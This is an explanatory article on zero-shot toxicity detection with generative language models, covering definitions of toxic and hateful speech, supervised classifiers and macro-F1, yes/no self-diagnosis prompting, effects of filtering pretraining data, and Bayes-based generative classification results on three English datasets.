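# Zero-shot toxicity detection with generative language models, and how it handles rare harms

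## How text is labelled as toxic, and why rare harms are difficult

Toxicity detection is the automatic labelling of text as harmful, for example as insulting, threatening or hateful. Online platforms use it to choose which posts to hide or send to a human moderator. Companies that build language models use it to clean the text they train on and to check what the models write. The standard tool is a supervised classifier, a model trained on texts that people have labelled. The best-known example is Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has run since 2017. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). Its last day of service will be December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Perspective API* page.

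Since about 2021, researchers have also tried zero-shot detection, in which they ask a general language model whether a text is toxic and give it no labelled examples of toxicity. Supporters expect this to help most where labelled examples are scarce, as with new slurs, toxicity implied without swear words, categories that appear once in several thousand posts, and languages with no dataset. Whether it does depends a good deal on which of these cases researchers test and what they compare the method with.

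### Toxic, hateful, offensive

Moderation datasets use the terms toxicity, hate speech and offensive language for overlapping things. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* gives Jigsaw's definition of toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment that is likely to make someone leave ...". Hate speech is narrower. *Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages* (Röttger, Nozza and colleagues, 2022) defines it as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people because they belong to one. Protection is typically based on characteristics such as race, religion and gender identity. *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of datasets for African languages, groups offensive language with abuse and gives swearing, name-calling and profanity as examples of both. In the review *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*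 (2021), offensive language is the broadest category, abusive language adds an element of intention, and hate speech falls within both.

Not everyone keeps to that order. Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026), in *From Specialization to Generalization*, merged 36 English datasets to train a single model, and they define "toxic" as vulgar or profane, whether or not the text attacks anyone. Two invented posts show how the definitions differ. "You're an idiot, stop posting" is toxic by Jigsaw's definition and abusive by the one in *AfriHate*, but it isn't hate speech, because it doesn't attack a group. "Nobody of that faith should teach our children" contains no vulgar or profane words, so it isn't toxic by Edman and colleagues' definition, but it is hate speech under any definition that covers calls for exclusion.

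Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, collected 20 definitions of hate speech from research papers, platform rules, official documents and two chatbots, and broke them down into 14 elements. Nearly all the definitions include a target and some problematic content, but only some cover implicit hate or the possible consequences of hate. Melis and colleagues count all hate speech as offensive language. Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020), in *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, point out that a widely used set of tweets from 2017 instead has "hateful" and "offensive" as mutually exclusive labels. They compared six public datasets and concluded that most such datasets are incompatible because their creators define equivalent concepts differently. Labels can also be inconsistent within a dataset. In Jigsaw's collection of Wikipedia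 comments, an insult is supposed to be a subtype of toxicity, yet Fortuna and colleagues found 301 comments labelled "insult" but not "toxic".

Dataset creators are sometimes careless with definitions. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, surveyed 135 datasets in 36 languages and found that 23 report no definition and 71 borrow an earlier one. The instructions given to annotators can also differ from the published definition. Hartmann and colleagues note that Jigsaw's public definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, whereas its instructions to annotators required only one of the two.

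But better documentation would not remove all of the variation, because people need different definitions of toxicity for different purposes. A platform enforcing its rules, a lawyer and a researcher studying radicalisation would each want their own. Definitions also change over time. Wang and colleagues cite Meta and X, which have both changed their policies on transphobic speech, and argue that no single definition could serve everyone and that dataset makers should state their assumptions instead.

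A supervised classifier learns a dataset's definition of "hateful" from the labels, but a prompted zero-shot model has only the word and any explanation in the prompt. If the prompted model scores badly on the dataset, it may be poor at detection or it may be using a different definition, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

### Building a supervised classifier

Dataset builders first collect texts. Random posts are mostly harmless, so labelling a random sample would waste most of the annotators' time, and builders filter the posts instead. The most common method is keyword search, which Wang and colleagues found in 73 of their 135 datasets. Other builders take comments from pages where hate is likely, or posts by particular users. Keyword search finds posts that contain words the builder already knew, so it catches harms phrased in other words only by chance.

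People then annotate the texts, which is slow work. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built its moderation classifier. The team wrote a taxonomy of categories and subcategories, drew up detailed instructions, and held regular sessions to settle borderline cases, because annotators with vague instructions rely on their own judgement and label inconsistently. Auditors then checked the labels. When almost all texts are harmless, annotators and auditors agree nearly all the time, even if they disagree on the harmful ones. So for each category the auditors reviewed ten texts labelled as harmful and ten to which the model gave a probability above 50%.

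The builder then fine-tunes a model such as BERT, which has already learned general patterns of language from unlabelled text, by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. The output is usually a score between 0 and 1, so a threshold must be set above which a text counts as toxic. A low threshold catches more harm but also flags more innocent posts. Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores against a set that was half toxic and half not, unlike any real stream of comments, so a score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance of harm. Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers mostly chose thresholds study by study without documenting the choice.

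The annotators read the policy, but the classifier is trained only on their labels. It has to infer the policy from what the texts labelled harmful have in common and how they differ from the rest, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains. This is the main reason the method needs so many labels, typically thousands, and it also means the builder has to retrain the classifier when the policy changes.

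### Accuracy, F1 and macro-F1

Deciding how many labels are enough requires a measure of success. Accuracy, the share of texts labelled correctly, is a poor one. If 10 of 100 posts are toxic, a classifier that labels every post harmless is 90% accurate but finds none of the toxic ones. A standard training set of Wikipedia comments, described in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* (2020), has similar proportions, with 15,362 toxic texts and 144,324 normal ones.

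The F1 score looks at one class at a time. Precision is the share of texts given a label that deserve it. Recall is the share of texts deserving the label that get it. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only if both are high. If 10 of 100 posts are toxic, a classifier that calls everything harmless has a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 1 on the harmless class, which gives an F1 of 0.95. Its F1 on the toxic class is 0 because it finds none of the toxic posts. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two, here 0.47. A second classifier that flags 12 posts and is right about 7 of them has an accuracy of 92%, compared with 90% for the first. Its F1 is 0.64 on toxic posts and 0.96 on harmless ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.80.

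Macro-F1 suits the study of rare harms because it counts each class equally, however small. Wang and Chang (2022) chose it for this reason in *Toxicity Detection with Generative Prompt-based Inference*, noting that a model that always gives the same label could reach 70% accuracy. But macro-F1 doesn't account for which kind of mistake is worse, and two classifiers with the same score can differ greatly in how many non-toxic posts they flag.

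Röttger and colleagues used that measure to test how performance depends on the number of labels. They fine-tuned models on random samples of 10 to 2,000 labelled posts in five languages and averaged the results over ten draws for each sample size. A model for Italian reached a macro-F1 of 0.40 with 20 labels, 0.73 with 200 and 0.79 with 2,000. About 42% of the posts in that Italian dataset are hateful, so a classifier that never predicts hate would score roughly 0.37. Training on 20 labels therefore improved on that baseline by only about 0.03, while going from 20 to 200 labels added 0.33 and going from 200 to 2,000 added 0.06.

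These are in-domain results, meaning the test posts came from the same source as the training posts, so they don't show that a couple of hundred labels are enough for other data. Röttger and colleagues also ran the models on Multilingual HateCheck, a suite of about 3,000 test cases per language that covers different kinds of hate as well as harmless texts that are easy to mistake for it. The Italian model with 2,000 labels scored 0.48 on this suite, because the extra labels had mostly taught it one dataset. More and better labels still help where they can be obtained. OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can beat its own newer model, which works directly from a written policy.

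### Four meanings of "long tail"

Papers on toxicity often say that a method helps with the long tail, the many kinds of harm that are each rare or have few labelled examples. The phrase covers at least four different problems, and success with one is weak evidence that a method will succeed with the others.

In the simplest kind of rare harm, the builder knows what the harm is but has few labelled examples of it. In the set of tweets that *On Cross-Dataset Generalization* uses for testing, 4,965 are labelled hateful, compared with 27,150 abusive and 53,851 normal. Narrower categories have even fewer examples. Markov and colleagues report that some of OpenAI's subcategories had very little harmful text even after several rounds of searching for it.

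Newly coined terms and newly attacked targets are difficult because a classifier reflects the language of the period when its training data was collected, and people change their words to evade moderation. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a cold-start problem, in which human moderators cannot label examples fast enough to keep up with new slang and coded hate. Hate against a new target can also use an entirely different vocabulary, so thousands of labels about one group may help little with another.

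Implicit toxicity is harmful meaning conveyed without slurs or swear words. Wang and colleagues give the example of antisemitic conspiracy theories about secret global control. Such text belongs in the long tail because word lists can't find it, which makes it hard to collect, and because people disagree about whether it is harmful, though there is no reason to think it is rare. Kath and colleagues cite a large machine-written dataset of mostly implicit statements, on which human annotators reached only moderate agreement about what was harmful. Such labels are scarce and noisy, which limits how well any detector can score against them.

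The last difficult case is languages with little labelled data. When Röttger and colleagues checked the largest public catalogue in May 2022, it listed 53 datasets for English and 57 for 24 other languages combined. Most of the world's languages had none. Ordinary insults are as common in these languages as in any other, and are rare only in the labelled data available for training a classifier.

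A harm can also be rare among posts but well represented in training data. Among the prompts that OpenAI sampled from its users, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% hateful threats. Annotators reading prompts at random would have to go through nearly six million to find a thousand hateful threats. Instead, OpenAI's team had the current version of the classifier score a large batch, then sent annotators a mixture of random texts, texts with high scores and texts about which the classifier was least certain. They repeated the cycle with the improved model. Markov and colleagues say that this procedure, called active learning, found up to 22 times as many harmful samples as random sampling for rare categories. Because there was hardly any public data on self-harm, they also had GPT-3 write examples to start from.

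A harm can be extremely rare in traffic yet well represented in training data. A zero-shot method has no obvious advantage in that case, because labelled examples already exist. The low base rate is a separate problem, and it affects every detector, trained or prompted. When almost all posts are harmless, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections.

### What a language model computes

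A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write text, a program picks a token using these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again.

The same numbers give the probability of a whole text. One multiplies the probability of the first token by that of the second given the first, then by that of the third given the first two, and so on:

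p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

If a model assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1 to the three tokens of a short text, the probability of the text is their product, 0.01. For a paragraph, the product can become too small for a computer to store accurately, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. The sum is called the log-likelihood, and in this example it is about −4.6 with natural logarithms. Placing a prompt before the text changes the token probabilities and therefore the log-likelihood.

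A generative language model such as GPT-2 can label text as toxic or harmless in two ways. In yes/no prompting, the prompt contains the text and a question about whether it is toxic, and the label comes from the model's answer or from the probabilities of "yes" and "no". In generative classification, the label depends on whether the text itself is more probable after a prompt asking for toxic text or after one asking for harmless text.

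Both methods are zero-shot if the model has had no labelled examples of the task, in the prompt or in training. The training condition is hard to check for recent models, because developers usually follow general training with instruction tuning on a large collection of tasks, which may include toxicity datasets. Melis and colleagues ran tests they call zero-shot on three open models. One of them, Flan-T5, had been instruction-tuned on other hate speech and toxicity data, and they found no clear information about the other two, Llama-3 and Mistral. An older use of the term, "zero-shot cross-lingual transfer", means training a supervised classifier on labelled posts in one language, such as English, and applying it to posts in another, such as Italian.

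### The case for prompting, as of 2022

Wang and Chang, of Carnegie Mellon University, compared the two prompting methods on GPT-2. In their introduction, they named four merits of zero-shot detection as reasons to try it, none of which follows from how a language model works.

The first merit concerns minority groups. In labelled data, mentions of a minority often occur in posts marked as toxic, and a classifier can learn to treat the mention itself as a sign of toxicity. An early version of Perspective gave the sentence "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score, and early versions of OpenAI's classifier marked the words "black women" as hateful with high confidence. Wang and Chang reasoned that a model without toxicity labels is less likely to learn such a link. They also raised the possibility of hidden bias, and the model could still pick up a link from its general training text, which contains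 plenty of abuse of minorities. Builders of supervised classifiers can also try to counter these links. Markov and colleagues added 69,000 made-up sentences that paired the same negative descriptions with groups of people and with harmless objects. On hateful content, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance across all thresholds and is 1 for a perfect classifier, rose from 0.417 to 0.551. A fair test of this merit has to count errors separately for each group, because an average over all posts can hide them.

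Prompting also avoids the work of labelling training data, which is expensive and exposes annotators to a lot of hateful text. Researchers still need labelled posts to test whether the detector works, and they also use labels if they choose the prompt by trying several wordings on labelled posts.

Third, Wang and Chang expected the method to be "potentially" more robust on long-tail cases, where models that rely on explicit keywords struggle. Their caution is justified. The argument applies best to implicit toxicity. It applies less well to new slurs, because a word coined after the language model was trained is missing from its data too, though the rest of the sentence may reveal the meaning. The argument doesn't cover languages with few labels, and a language with no hate speech dataset may well have had little text of any kind in the model's training data.

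The fourth merit is flexibility. If a platform adds a category or changes the boundary of an existing one, the owner of a supervised classifier has to relabel data and retrain, whereas the user of a prompted model edits the prompt. This works only if the model applies the definition it is given, which it may not do. When Melis and colleagues varied the detail in the definitions of hate speech they gave their three models, performance changed, but not in the same way for each model. On some tests a more detailed definition mainly reduced the number of hateful posts missed, and on others it mainly reduced the number of harmless posts flagged.

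## Asking the model a yes/no question: the self-diagnosis experiment of 2021

Yes/no prompting for toxicity began as a way to have a language model check its own writing. Models trained on web text sometimes produce abuse. In *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021) tested whether a model could recognise such text in its own output with no training for the task, which they called self-diagnosis. The method doesn't depend on who wrote the text, so it can equally be used to label social media posts.

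### From the question to a label

The prompt has three lines. The first is the text to be checked, in quotation marks. The second is "Question: Does the above text contain y?", with a short description of the harm in place of y. The third is just "Answer:". For the sentence "I'm going to hunt you down!", Schick and colleagues give "a threat" as the description. The method uses only the probabilities that the model gives to "Yes" and "No" as the next token:

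p(y | x) = p("Yes") / (p("Yes") + p("No"))

Here x is the text, and both probabilities on the right are the model's probabilities after the whole prompt. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.03 and "No" a probability of 0.01. The score is then 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.01) = 0.75. The remaining 0.96 goes to other words, which is unsurprising because the model was trained to continue web pages rather than answer questions.

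A score of 0.75 doesn't mean a 75% chance that the text is a threat, because some models tend to score "Yes" highly whatever the text is. If a model gives harmless texts about 0.7 and threats about 0.8, a threshold of 0.5 would label everything a threat, while a threshold of 0.75 would separate the two groups. Schick and colleagues therefore chose their threshold using 2,000 examples that they set aside for the purpose.

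### How well the answers matched Perspective

The experiment covered six attributes that Perspective API scores: toxicity, severe toxicity, sexually explicit language, threats, profanity and identity attacks. Schick and colleagues took most of the descriptions from Perspective's documentation with small changes. They described toxicity, for example, as "rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language". The texts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a public dataset that includes tens of thousands of sentences written by GPT-2. For each attribute, they took the 10,000 sentences with the highest Perspective scores and the 10,000 with the lowest, and counted a sentence as having the attribute if its score was above 50%.

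The experiment covered four sizes of GPT-2, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and two sizes of T5, another family of language models, with 2.8 and 11 billion. It used a version of T5 that had not been fine-tuned on other tasks, which makes it a cleaner zero-shot test than most later ones.

Larger models did better. The smallest GPT-2 was no better than chance on any of the six attributes. GPT-2 XL, the largest of that family, averaged 72.7% accuracy, and its scores correlated with Perspective's at 0.51, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is no linear relation. The largest T5 reached 87.3% accuracy and a correlation of 0.74. A big enough model evidently learns something about toxicity from ordinary pretraining, which Schick and colleagues called surprising.

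The 87.3% is harder to interpret because it measures agreement with another classifier, Perspective. In a later part of the same work, Schick and colleagues had people judge GPT-2 XL's continuations of 100 prompts chosen from a set that tends to provoke toxic text. Perspective marked 69% of the continuations as toxic, and the human annotators marked 39%. Perspective also gave a toxicity score of 79% to a sentence about putting a semen sample in a glass tube. Its labels changed over time as well. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that rescored the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts with a later version of the service, which Jigsaw had retrained without notice, and found 49% fewer toxic prompts. The same experiment run a few years later could therefore have been scored against quite different labels.

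Schick and colleagues also made the task easier by using only texts from the two ends of Perspective's range. This excluded the middling cases, which a moderator would most want help with, and such a selection tends to raise the correlation. They note that GPT-2 XL's correlation with Perspective on toxicity, 0.64, is close to the 0.65 that an earlier study found between Perspective and human annotators, but the two figures come from different samples, so they don't show that GPT-2 XL matches Perspective as well as people do.

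The models were given no labelled examples, but the accuracy figures depend on a threshold set using 2,000 of them. Someone facing a new kind of harm wouldn't have those examples. The correlations need no threshold, so they are better evidence for a purely zero-shot method.

For rare harms, the most serious problem is the labels, which came from Perspective. Perspective can rely too much on individual words and often misses implicit hate, so a prompted model could be marked wrong for correctly flagging an insinuation. All six attributes already had a trained classifier, and all the texts were in English. The experiment therefore does not directly support the claim that prompting helps with rare harms. When Wang and Chang tried yes/no prompting with GPT-2 on posts that people had labelled, it did little better than random guessing.

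Schick and colleagues have some evidence that doesn't depend on Perspective. They used the same descriptions to make GPT-2 XL write less toxic text, which they called self-debiasing. At each step, the program compares the probability of every possible next word with its probability after an added opening such as "The following text contains a threat". If the opening makes a word more likely, the program lowers that word's probability. Human annotators judged 39% of the ordinary continuations toxic, compared with 19.7% of those written with self-debiasing. So a short description shifts the model's word probabilities towards text that people find toxic, and generative classification relies on a similar effect.

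### Changing the wording

Schick and colleagues also tested how much the results depended on the prompt. Replacing "Yes" and "No" with "true" and "false", or changing individual words in the question, made little difference. Accuracy fell slightly without the quotation marks, perhaps because they show where "the above text" starts and stops. Removing "Question:" and "Answer:" greatly reduced the performance of almost every model, which Schick and colleagues found somewhat surprising and did not explain. Perhaps a one-word reply is no longer a likely continuation without "Answer:", so the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" have little to do with the text.

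The description of the harm affected some models more than others. Given only the phrase "toxic language", the smaller models performed at chance, while the larger ones still worked reasonably well. GPT-2 XL did about equally well with every description. Both T5 models did better with Perspective's definition than with "toxic language" or "offensive, abusive or hateful language". Because Perspective had also supplied the labels, this result is consistent with the T5 models making some use of the definition. A platform that wants to change its rules by editing a prompt needs a model that uses the definition in the prompt.

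### Where the ability might come from

GPT-2 was not trained specifically to detect toxicity, so any ability to do so must come from its pretraining text. Wang and Chang suggest that toxic language on the web often appears alongside someone's judgment of it. A page may quote a comment and call it racist, or open with a warning about offensive content. A model trained to predict the next word on such pages would learn which judgments go with which kinds of text.

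This is plausible, but Wang and Chang didn't test it. They also worried that, if it were true, models might lose the ability to detect toxicity. Developers increasingly filter toxic text out of pretraining data, and a thorough filter might remove both the quoted abuse and the judgment that accompanies it.

Wang and Chang suspected that such filtering explained GPT-2's poor results in their experiment, but that seems unlikely. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) lists the filters behind well-known models and gives none for toxicity for GPT-2. T5's developers did use one, which discarded every web page containing a word from a list of obscenities, yet T5 did best in the 2021 experiment. The largest T5 has about seven times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL and might have done better still if trained on unfiltered text, but the word filter clearly didn't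 destroy its ability to detect toxicity.

Schick and colleagues applied self-debiasing to two versions of BERT, which were trained on Wikipedia and books, and to RoBERTa, whose training data also included web pages that probably contained much more biased text. On a test of social stereotypes, RoBERTa improved by 6.7 points and the BERT models by 3.7 and 3.3. The researchers suggest that exposure to biased text made RoBERTa better at recognising it. But RoBERTa also started with the most bias, so it had more room to improve.

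### What happens when developers filter the data

Longpre and colleagues directly tested the effect of filtering by pretraining 1.5-billion-parameter models on different versions of the same web data. They scored the documents with Perspective and removed those above a threshold, which they varied from 0.95 down to 0.3. The strictest filter removed 39% of the data. Models trained on more heavily filtered data produced less toxic text but were worse at identifying toxicity.

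The decline is unlikely to have come from having less data, because when they removed the *least* toxic 8% instead, the resulting model was the best at identifying toxicity on every dataset they tried. The losses may be modest in practice. In a related experiment on another collection of text, leaving out all the books lowered identification scores by 1.3%, and leaving out one large set of web pages lowered them by 1.5%, though both were among the sources with the most toxic text.

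Longpre and colleagues measured all this after fine-tuning each model on labelled toxicity data, so their results are about supervised classifiers. Fine-tuning didn't make up for what the filter had removed. If filtering weakens prompted models, it probably also weakens competing trained classifiers built on models with filtered pretraining data.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing the worry about prompting in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They raised the 4chan share from 0 to 25% in steps of five points and trained two models at each step to reduce the effect of chance. They then asked each model yes/no questions about statements in ToxiGen, a machine-written dataset of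 mostly implicit toxicity about 13 demographic groups, and compared the answers with human labels. Detection improved steadily as the share of 4chan text rose.

Models trained on more 4chan text were also trained on more text overall, but their average scores on eight general benchmarks hardly changed, so general ability probably doesn't explain the improvement. Li and colleagues also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the internal activity of two of the models. The probes' accuracy at separating toxic from harmless statements was on average about one percentage point higher for the model trained with 25% 4chan text than for the one trained without any.

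This is good evidence that exposure to toxic text helps a small model detect toxicity, including implicit toxicity. It isn't quite a zero-shot result, because each prompt included four worked examples to get the model to answer "yes" or "no". It also doesn't settle whether Wang and Chang were right about the cause. Li and colleagues added raw forum posts, not pages where someone judges abuse, so seeing toxic language may help even without the judgments. However, 4chan users do comment on each other's posts, so the two aren't fully separate. A billion-parameter model trained with 25% 4chan text also differs greatly from a commercial model with a light filter. Li and colleagues call 25% exaggerated and don't recommend it.

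Models trained on more toxic data write more toxic text. With 10% 4chan data, the average toxicity of Olmo's output on ToxiGen prompts rose from 41 to 50 on a scale of 100. But the toxicity was easier to reduce. When Li and colleagues shifted the models' internal activity away from toxicity as they wrote, using the weakest of three settings, the score fell to 16, compared with 36 for the model trained only on clean text.

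Research on filtering medical text helps explain why toxicity may be a difficult case. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from pretraining data and found that probes could still tell medical words from others nearly as well as in an unfiltered model. The gap shrank as the models grew, but the probes struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. Their explanation is that the filtered model can recognise medicine as unfamiliar but can't make distinctions within it. A model can't rely on unfamiliarity to recognise toxicity, because toxic posts consist largely of words it has seen in harmless contexts. Rathi and Radford didn't test toxicity, but their explanation fits what Longpre and Li found.

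*Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering text related to biological weapons out of training data, suggests that filtering can durably remove precise knowledge, but not tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without knowing anything in particular. If so, filtering may weaken the detection of rare harms most. A model can probably recognise an ordinary insult from general knowledge of language, but to recognise a coded slur it has to know what the term refers to. This remains a guess, because none of these experiments measured slurs separately.

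Developers still filter pretraining data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing sexual and other unsafe content from a new model's data, and plans for future filters that target individual harms. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, propose a filter that could in principle remove abuse and keep the pages that discuss it. It sorts web pages into safe, toxic and "topical", where topical pages discuss a harm without promoting it. They estimate that toxic pages make up 2.1 to 4.1% of large web datasets and topical pages 3.4 to 10.6%. Their filter has an F1 of 0.85 on toxic pages overall but only 0.51 on hate and violence. Most of its false alarms are pages that report hateful statements or violent incidents without endorsing them. If Wang and Chang are right, models learn to recognise hate partly from such pages.

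## Scoring the text instead of asking a question: the 2022 experiment

Generative classification, which Wang and Chang tested in 2022, uses the probability of the text itself, whereas yes/no prompting uses only the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Other researchers had already found that certain prompts make a language model write hateful text, and Wang and Chang reasoned that they could use the same effect to detect it.

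### From Bayes' rule to a label

The method starts from Bayes' rule. For a post x,

p(toxic | x) = p(x | toxic) × p(toxic) / [p(x | toxic) × p(toxic) + p(x | harmless) × p(harmless)]

Here p(toxic) is the prior, the share of all posts that are toxic, and p(x | toxic) is the probability that a toxic post has exactly these words. A supervised classifier usually estimates the left side directly, while generative classification estimates the parts on the right and combines them.

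Nobody can look up p(x | toxic), so Wang and Chang replaced it with the probability that GPT-2 gives to the post after a prompt. They used a pair of prompts, "Write a text that contains y" and "Write a text that doesn't contain y", where y describes the harm. The program puts the toxic prompt in front of the post and adds up the log-probabilities of the post's tokens, leaving out those of the prompt:

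s₊ = log p(x₁ | toxic prompt) + log p(x₂ | toxic prompt, x₁) + …

It then does the same with the harmless prompt to get s₋. If toxic and harmless posts are equally common, the two priors cancel and Bayes' rule becomes

p(toxic | x) = exp(s₊) / (exp(s₊) + exp(s₋)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s₊ − s₋)))

So only the difference s₊ − s₋ matters. This is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the post is toxic to the probability that it is harmless. If it is above zero, the probability that the post is toxic is above 0.5, and the post counts as toxic.

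Wang and Chang's formula assumes equal priors, but they don't discuss this assumption. In *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification* (2021), Min, Lewis and colleagues had applied the same idea to tasks such as sorting film reviews and news stories, and had explicitly assumed that every class has the same prior.

The method also assumes that the text GPT-2 predicts after the prompt resembles real toxic posts. This is doubtful because, on a web page, the words "Write a text that contains…" would more naturally introduce a writing exercise than a tweet. The method can still work if this mismatch lowers both sums by about the same amount.

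### A worked example

Suppose a post has 20 tokens. After the harmless prompt, their natural log-probabilities average −4.0, so s₋ = −80. After the toxic prompt, they average −3.9, so s₊ = −78. The increase of 0.1 makes each token about 10% more probable on average. The log-odds are −78 − (−80) = 2.0. Since exp(2.0) is about 7.39, the probability that the post is toxic is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1) = 0.88.

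The gain can also come from a single word. A post with one insult that gains 2.95 nats and 19 ordinary words that lose 0.05 each also totals 2.0. A post with no offensive word can still score as toxic if many of its words are each slightly more probable after the toxic prompt, which is the best theoretical reason to expect the method to work on implicit toxicity.

With 100 tokens and the same gain per token, the log-odds are 10 and the probability is 0.99995. Errors add up in the same way. Suppose the toxic prompt raises the log-probability of informal writing by 0.02 nats per token, whether or not the writing is toxic. A harmless informal post of 100 tokens would then reach log-odds of 2.0. Min and colleagues divided their scores by the length of the text, which would stop the confidence from growing with length. It wouldn't change any labels here, because both sums cover the same tokens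 and dividing them by the same number keeps the sign of their difference.

The posts in these experiments are mostly short. Posts in HateXplain, one of the three datasets that Wang and Chang used, average about 23 tokens (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020).

### The assumption that half of all posts are toxic

The 0.88 in the example is correct only if half of all posts are toxic. If 1% are, the prior odds are 1 to 99. Multiplying them by 7.39, as Bayes' rule requires, gives odds of about 0.075, or a probability of 0.07, so the post is probably harmless even though its two sums haven't changed.

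A prior of 1% subtracts about 4.6 from every log-odds score. The method would then classify a 20-token post as toxic only if it gained an average of 0.23 nats per token, rather than any amount above zero.

Equal priors cause less error on research datasets, because the people who build them look for toxic posts. The first dataset in the experiment was SBIC, the Social Bias Inference Corpus, from *Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019). Annotators gave an "offensive" label 44.8% of the time. *Social Bias Frames* also cites an estimate that less than 4% of online content is toxic. With a prior of 4%, the example post would have a 0.24 probability of being toxic.

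A platform that knows its base rate can add the correction itself, without labelled training data. But the accuracy of the corrected score depends on the accuracy of the original, and Wang and Chang didn't check whether posts scored at 0.88 were toxic 88% of the time. The correction moves every score by the same amount, so it doesn't change how posts are ranked. It matters for a platform that hides posts automatically, but much less for moderators who start with the highest scores and work down.

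### Adding unlabelled posts

Wang and Chang also tested a version in which the model sees sample posts from the dataset, without their labels. They drew a few posts at random and scored the text once with each sample u added to the prompt. With k samples, the toxic score is

s₊ = Σᵢ Σₜ log p(xₜ | toxic prompt, uᵢ, earlier tokens of x)

and the harmless score uses the same samples with the other prompt. Min and colleagues had combined examples in a similar way, but theirs came with labels.

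The samples presumably help because they lead GPT-2 to assign a higher probability to text in the same style. Hashtags, user names and slang are more likely after another tweet than after a formal instruction. With style accounted for, more of the difference between the two sums may be due to toxicity. Wang and Chang similarly suggest that the samples help the model generate text that matches the target data.

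The formula adds the k scores instead of averaging them, which makes the probabilities hard to trust. If five samples each gave log-odds of 2.0, the total would be 10, so the method would assign a probability close to 1 after reading the same post five times. Averaging the scores would give the same label.

This version still counts as zero-shot because nobody has labelled the samples, but the samples do carry information. HateXplain consists of posts found by searching for a list of hateful and offensive words, so a few random posts from it will often include some hate. A platform that sampled its ordinary traffic would get almost entirely harmless posts, and Wang and Chang didn't test whether those help as much.

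### Results on three datasets

The main comparison used GPT-2 large, the second largest of the four GPT-2 models. All three datasets are in English, and each defines the positive class differently. SBIC has 44,671 posts, many from forums for offensive jokes, and a post counts as positive if it could offend anyone. HateXplain has about 20,000 posts from Twitter and from Gab, a site with a large far-right presence. Wang and Chang say it targets hate against a group, so a crude insult to one person doesn't count. Any profanity makes a tweet offensive in "Civility", Wang and Chang's name for the 14,100 tweets introduced in *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media* (Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues, 2019).

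None of the methods compared was trained on toxicity labels. The word list flags any post that contains a listed word. Embedding similarity uses a separate neural network to turn sentences into lists of numbers, then checks whether a post is closer to a description of toxic text or of harmless text. The table gives macro-F1 scores.

| Method | SBIC | HateXplain | Civility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
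| Word list | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Yes/no prompting | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Generative classification | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Generative classification with samples | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Without samples, scoring the text was no better overall than asking a question. Generative classification averages 0.52 across the three datasets and yes/no prompting 0.53. With samples, generative classification averages 0.58, and Wang and Chang base their conclusion that the generative method is better on this result. But they gave samples only to the generative method. Yes/no prompts can include unlabelled posts too, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the samples from the effect of scoring the text.

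It's also unclear how much the samples improved detection. Wang and Chang report F1 separately for toxic and harmless posts, and accuracy can be calculated from the two scores. On Civility, adding samples raised F1 on toxic posts from 0.21 to 0.50 but lowered it on harmless ones from 0.77 to 0.64, which means accuracy fell from about 64% to 58%. Accuracy also fell on HateXplain, from about 63% to 60%, and stayed at about 60% on SBIC. So the samples made GPT-2 flag more posts without making more of its labels correct. That may still be worthwhile, since a detector that misses most toxic posts is of little use, but lowering the threshold for flagging posts might have achieved some of the same improvement.

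The word list has the best score on Civility by a clear margin. The dataset's definition of offensive may explain this. If any profanity makes a tweet offensive, a list of profanities will find many of the offensive tweets, and a model that recognised a friendly swear word as harmless would be marked wrong. Wang and Chang instead attribute the result to the tweets having been collected by keyword. That is less likely, because Zampieri and colleagues, who built the dataset, mostly searched for ordinary phrases and political terms, such as "she is", "gun control" and "liberals", rather than swear words.

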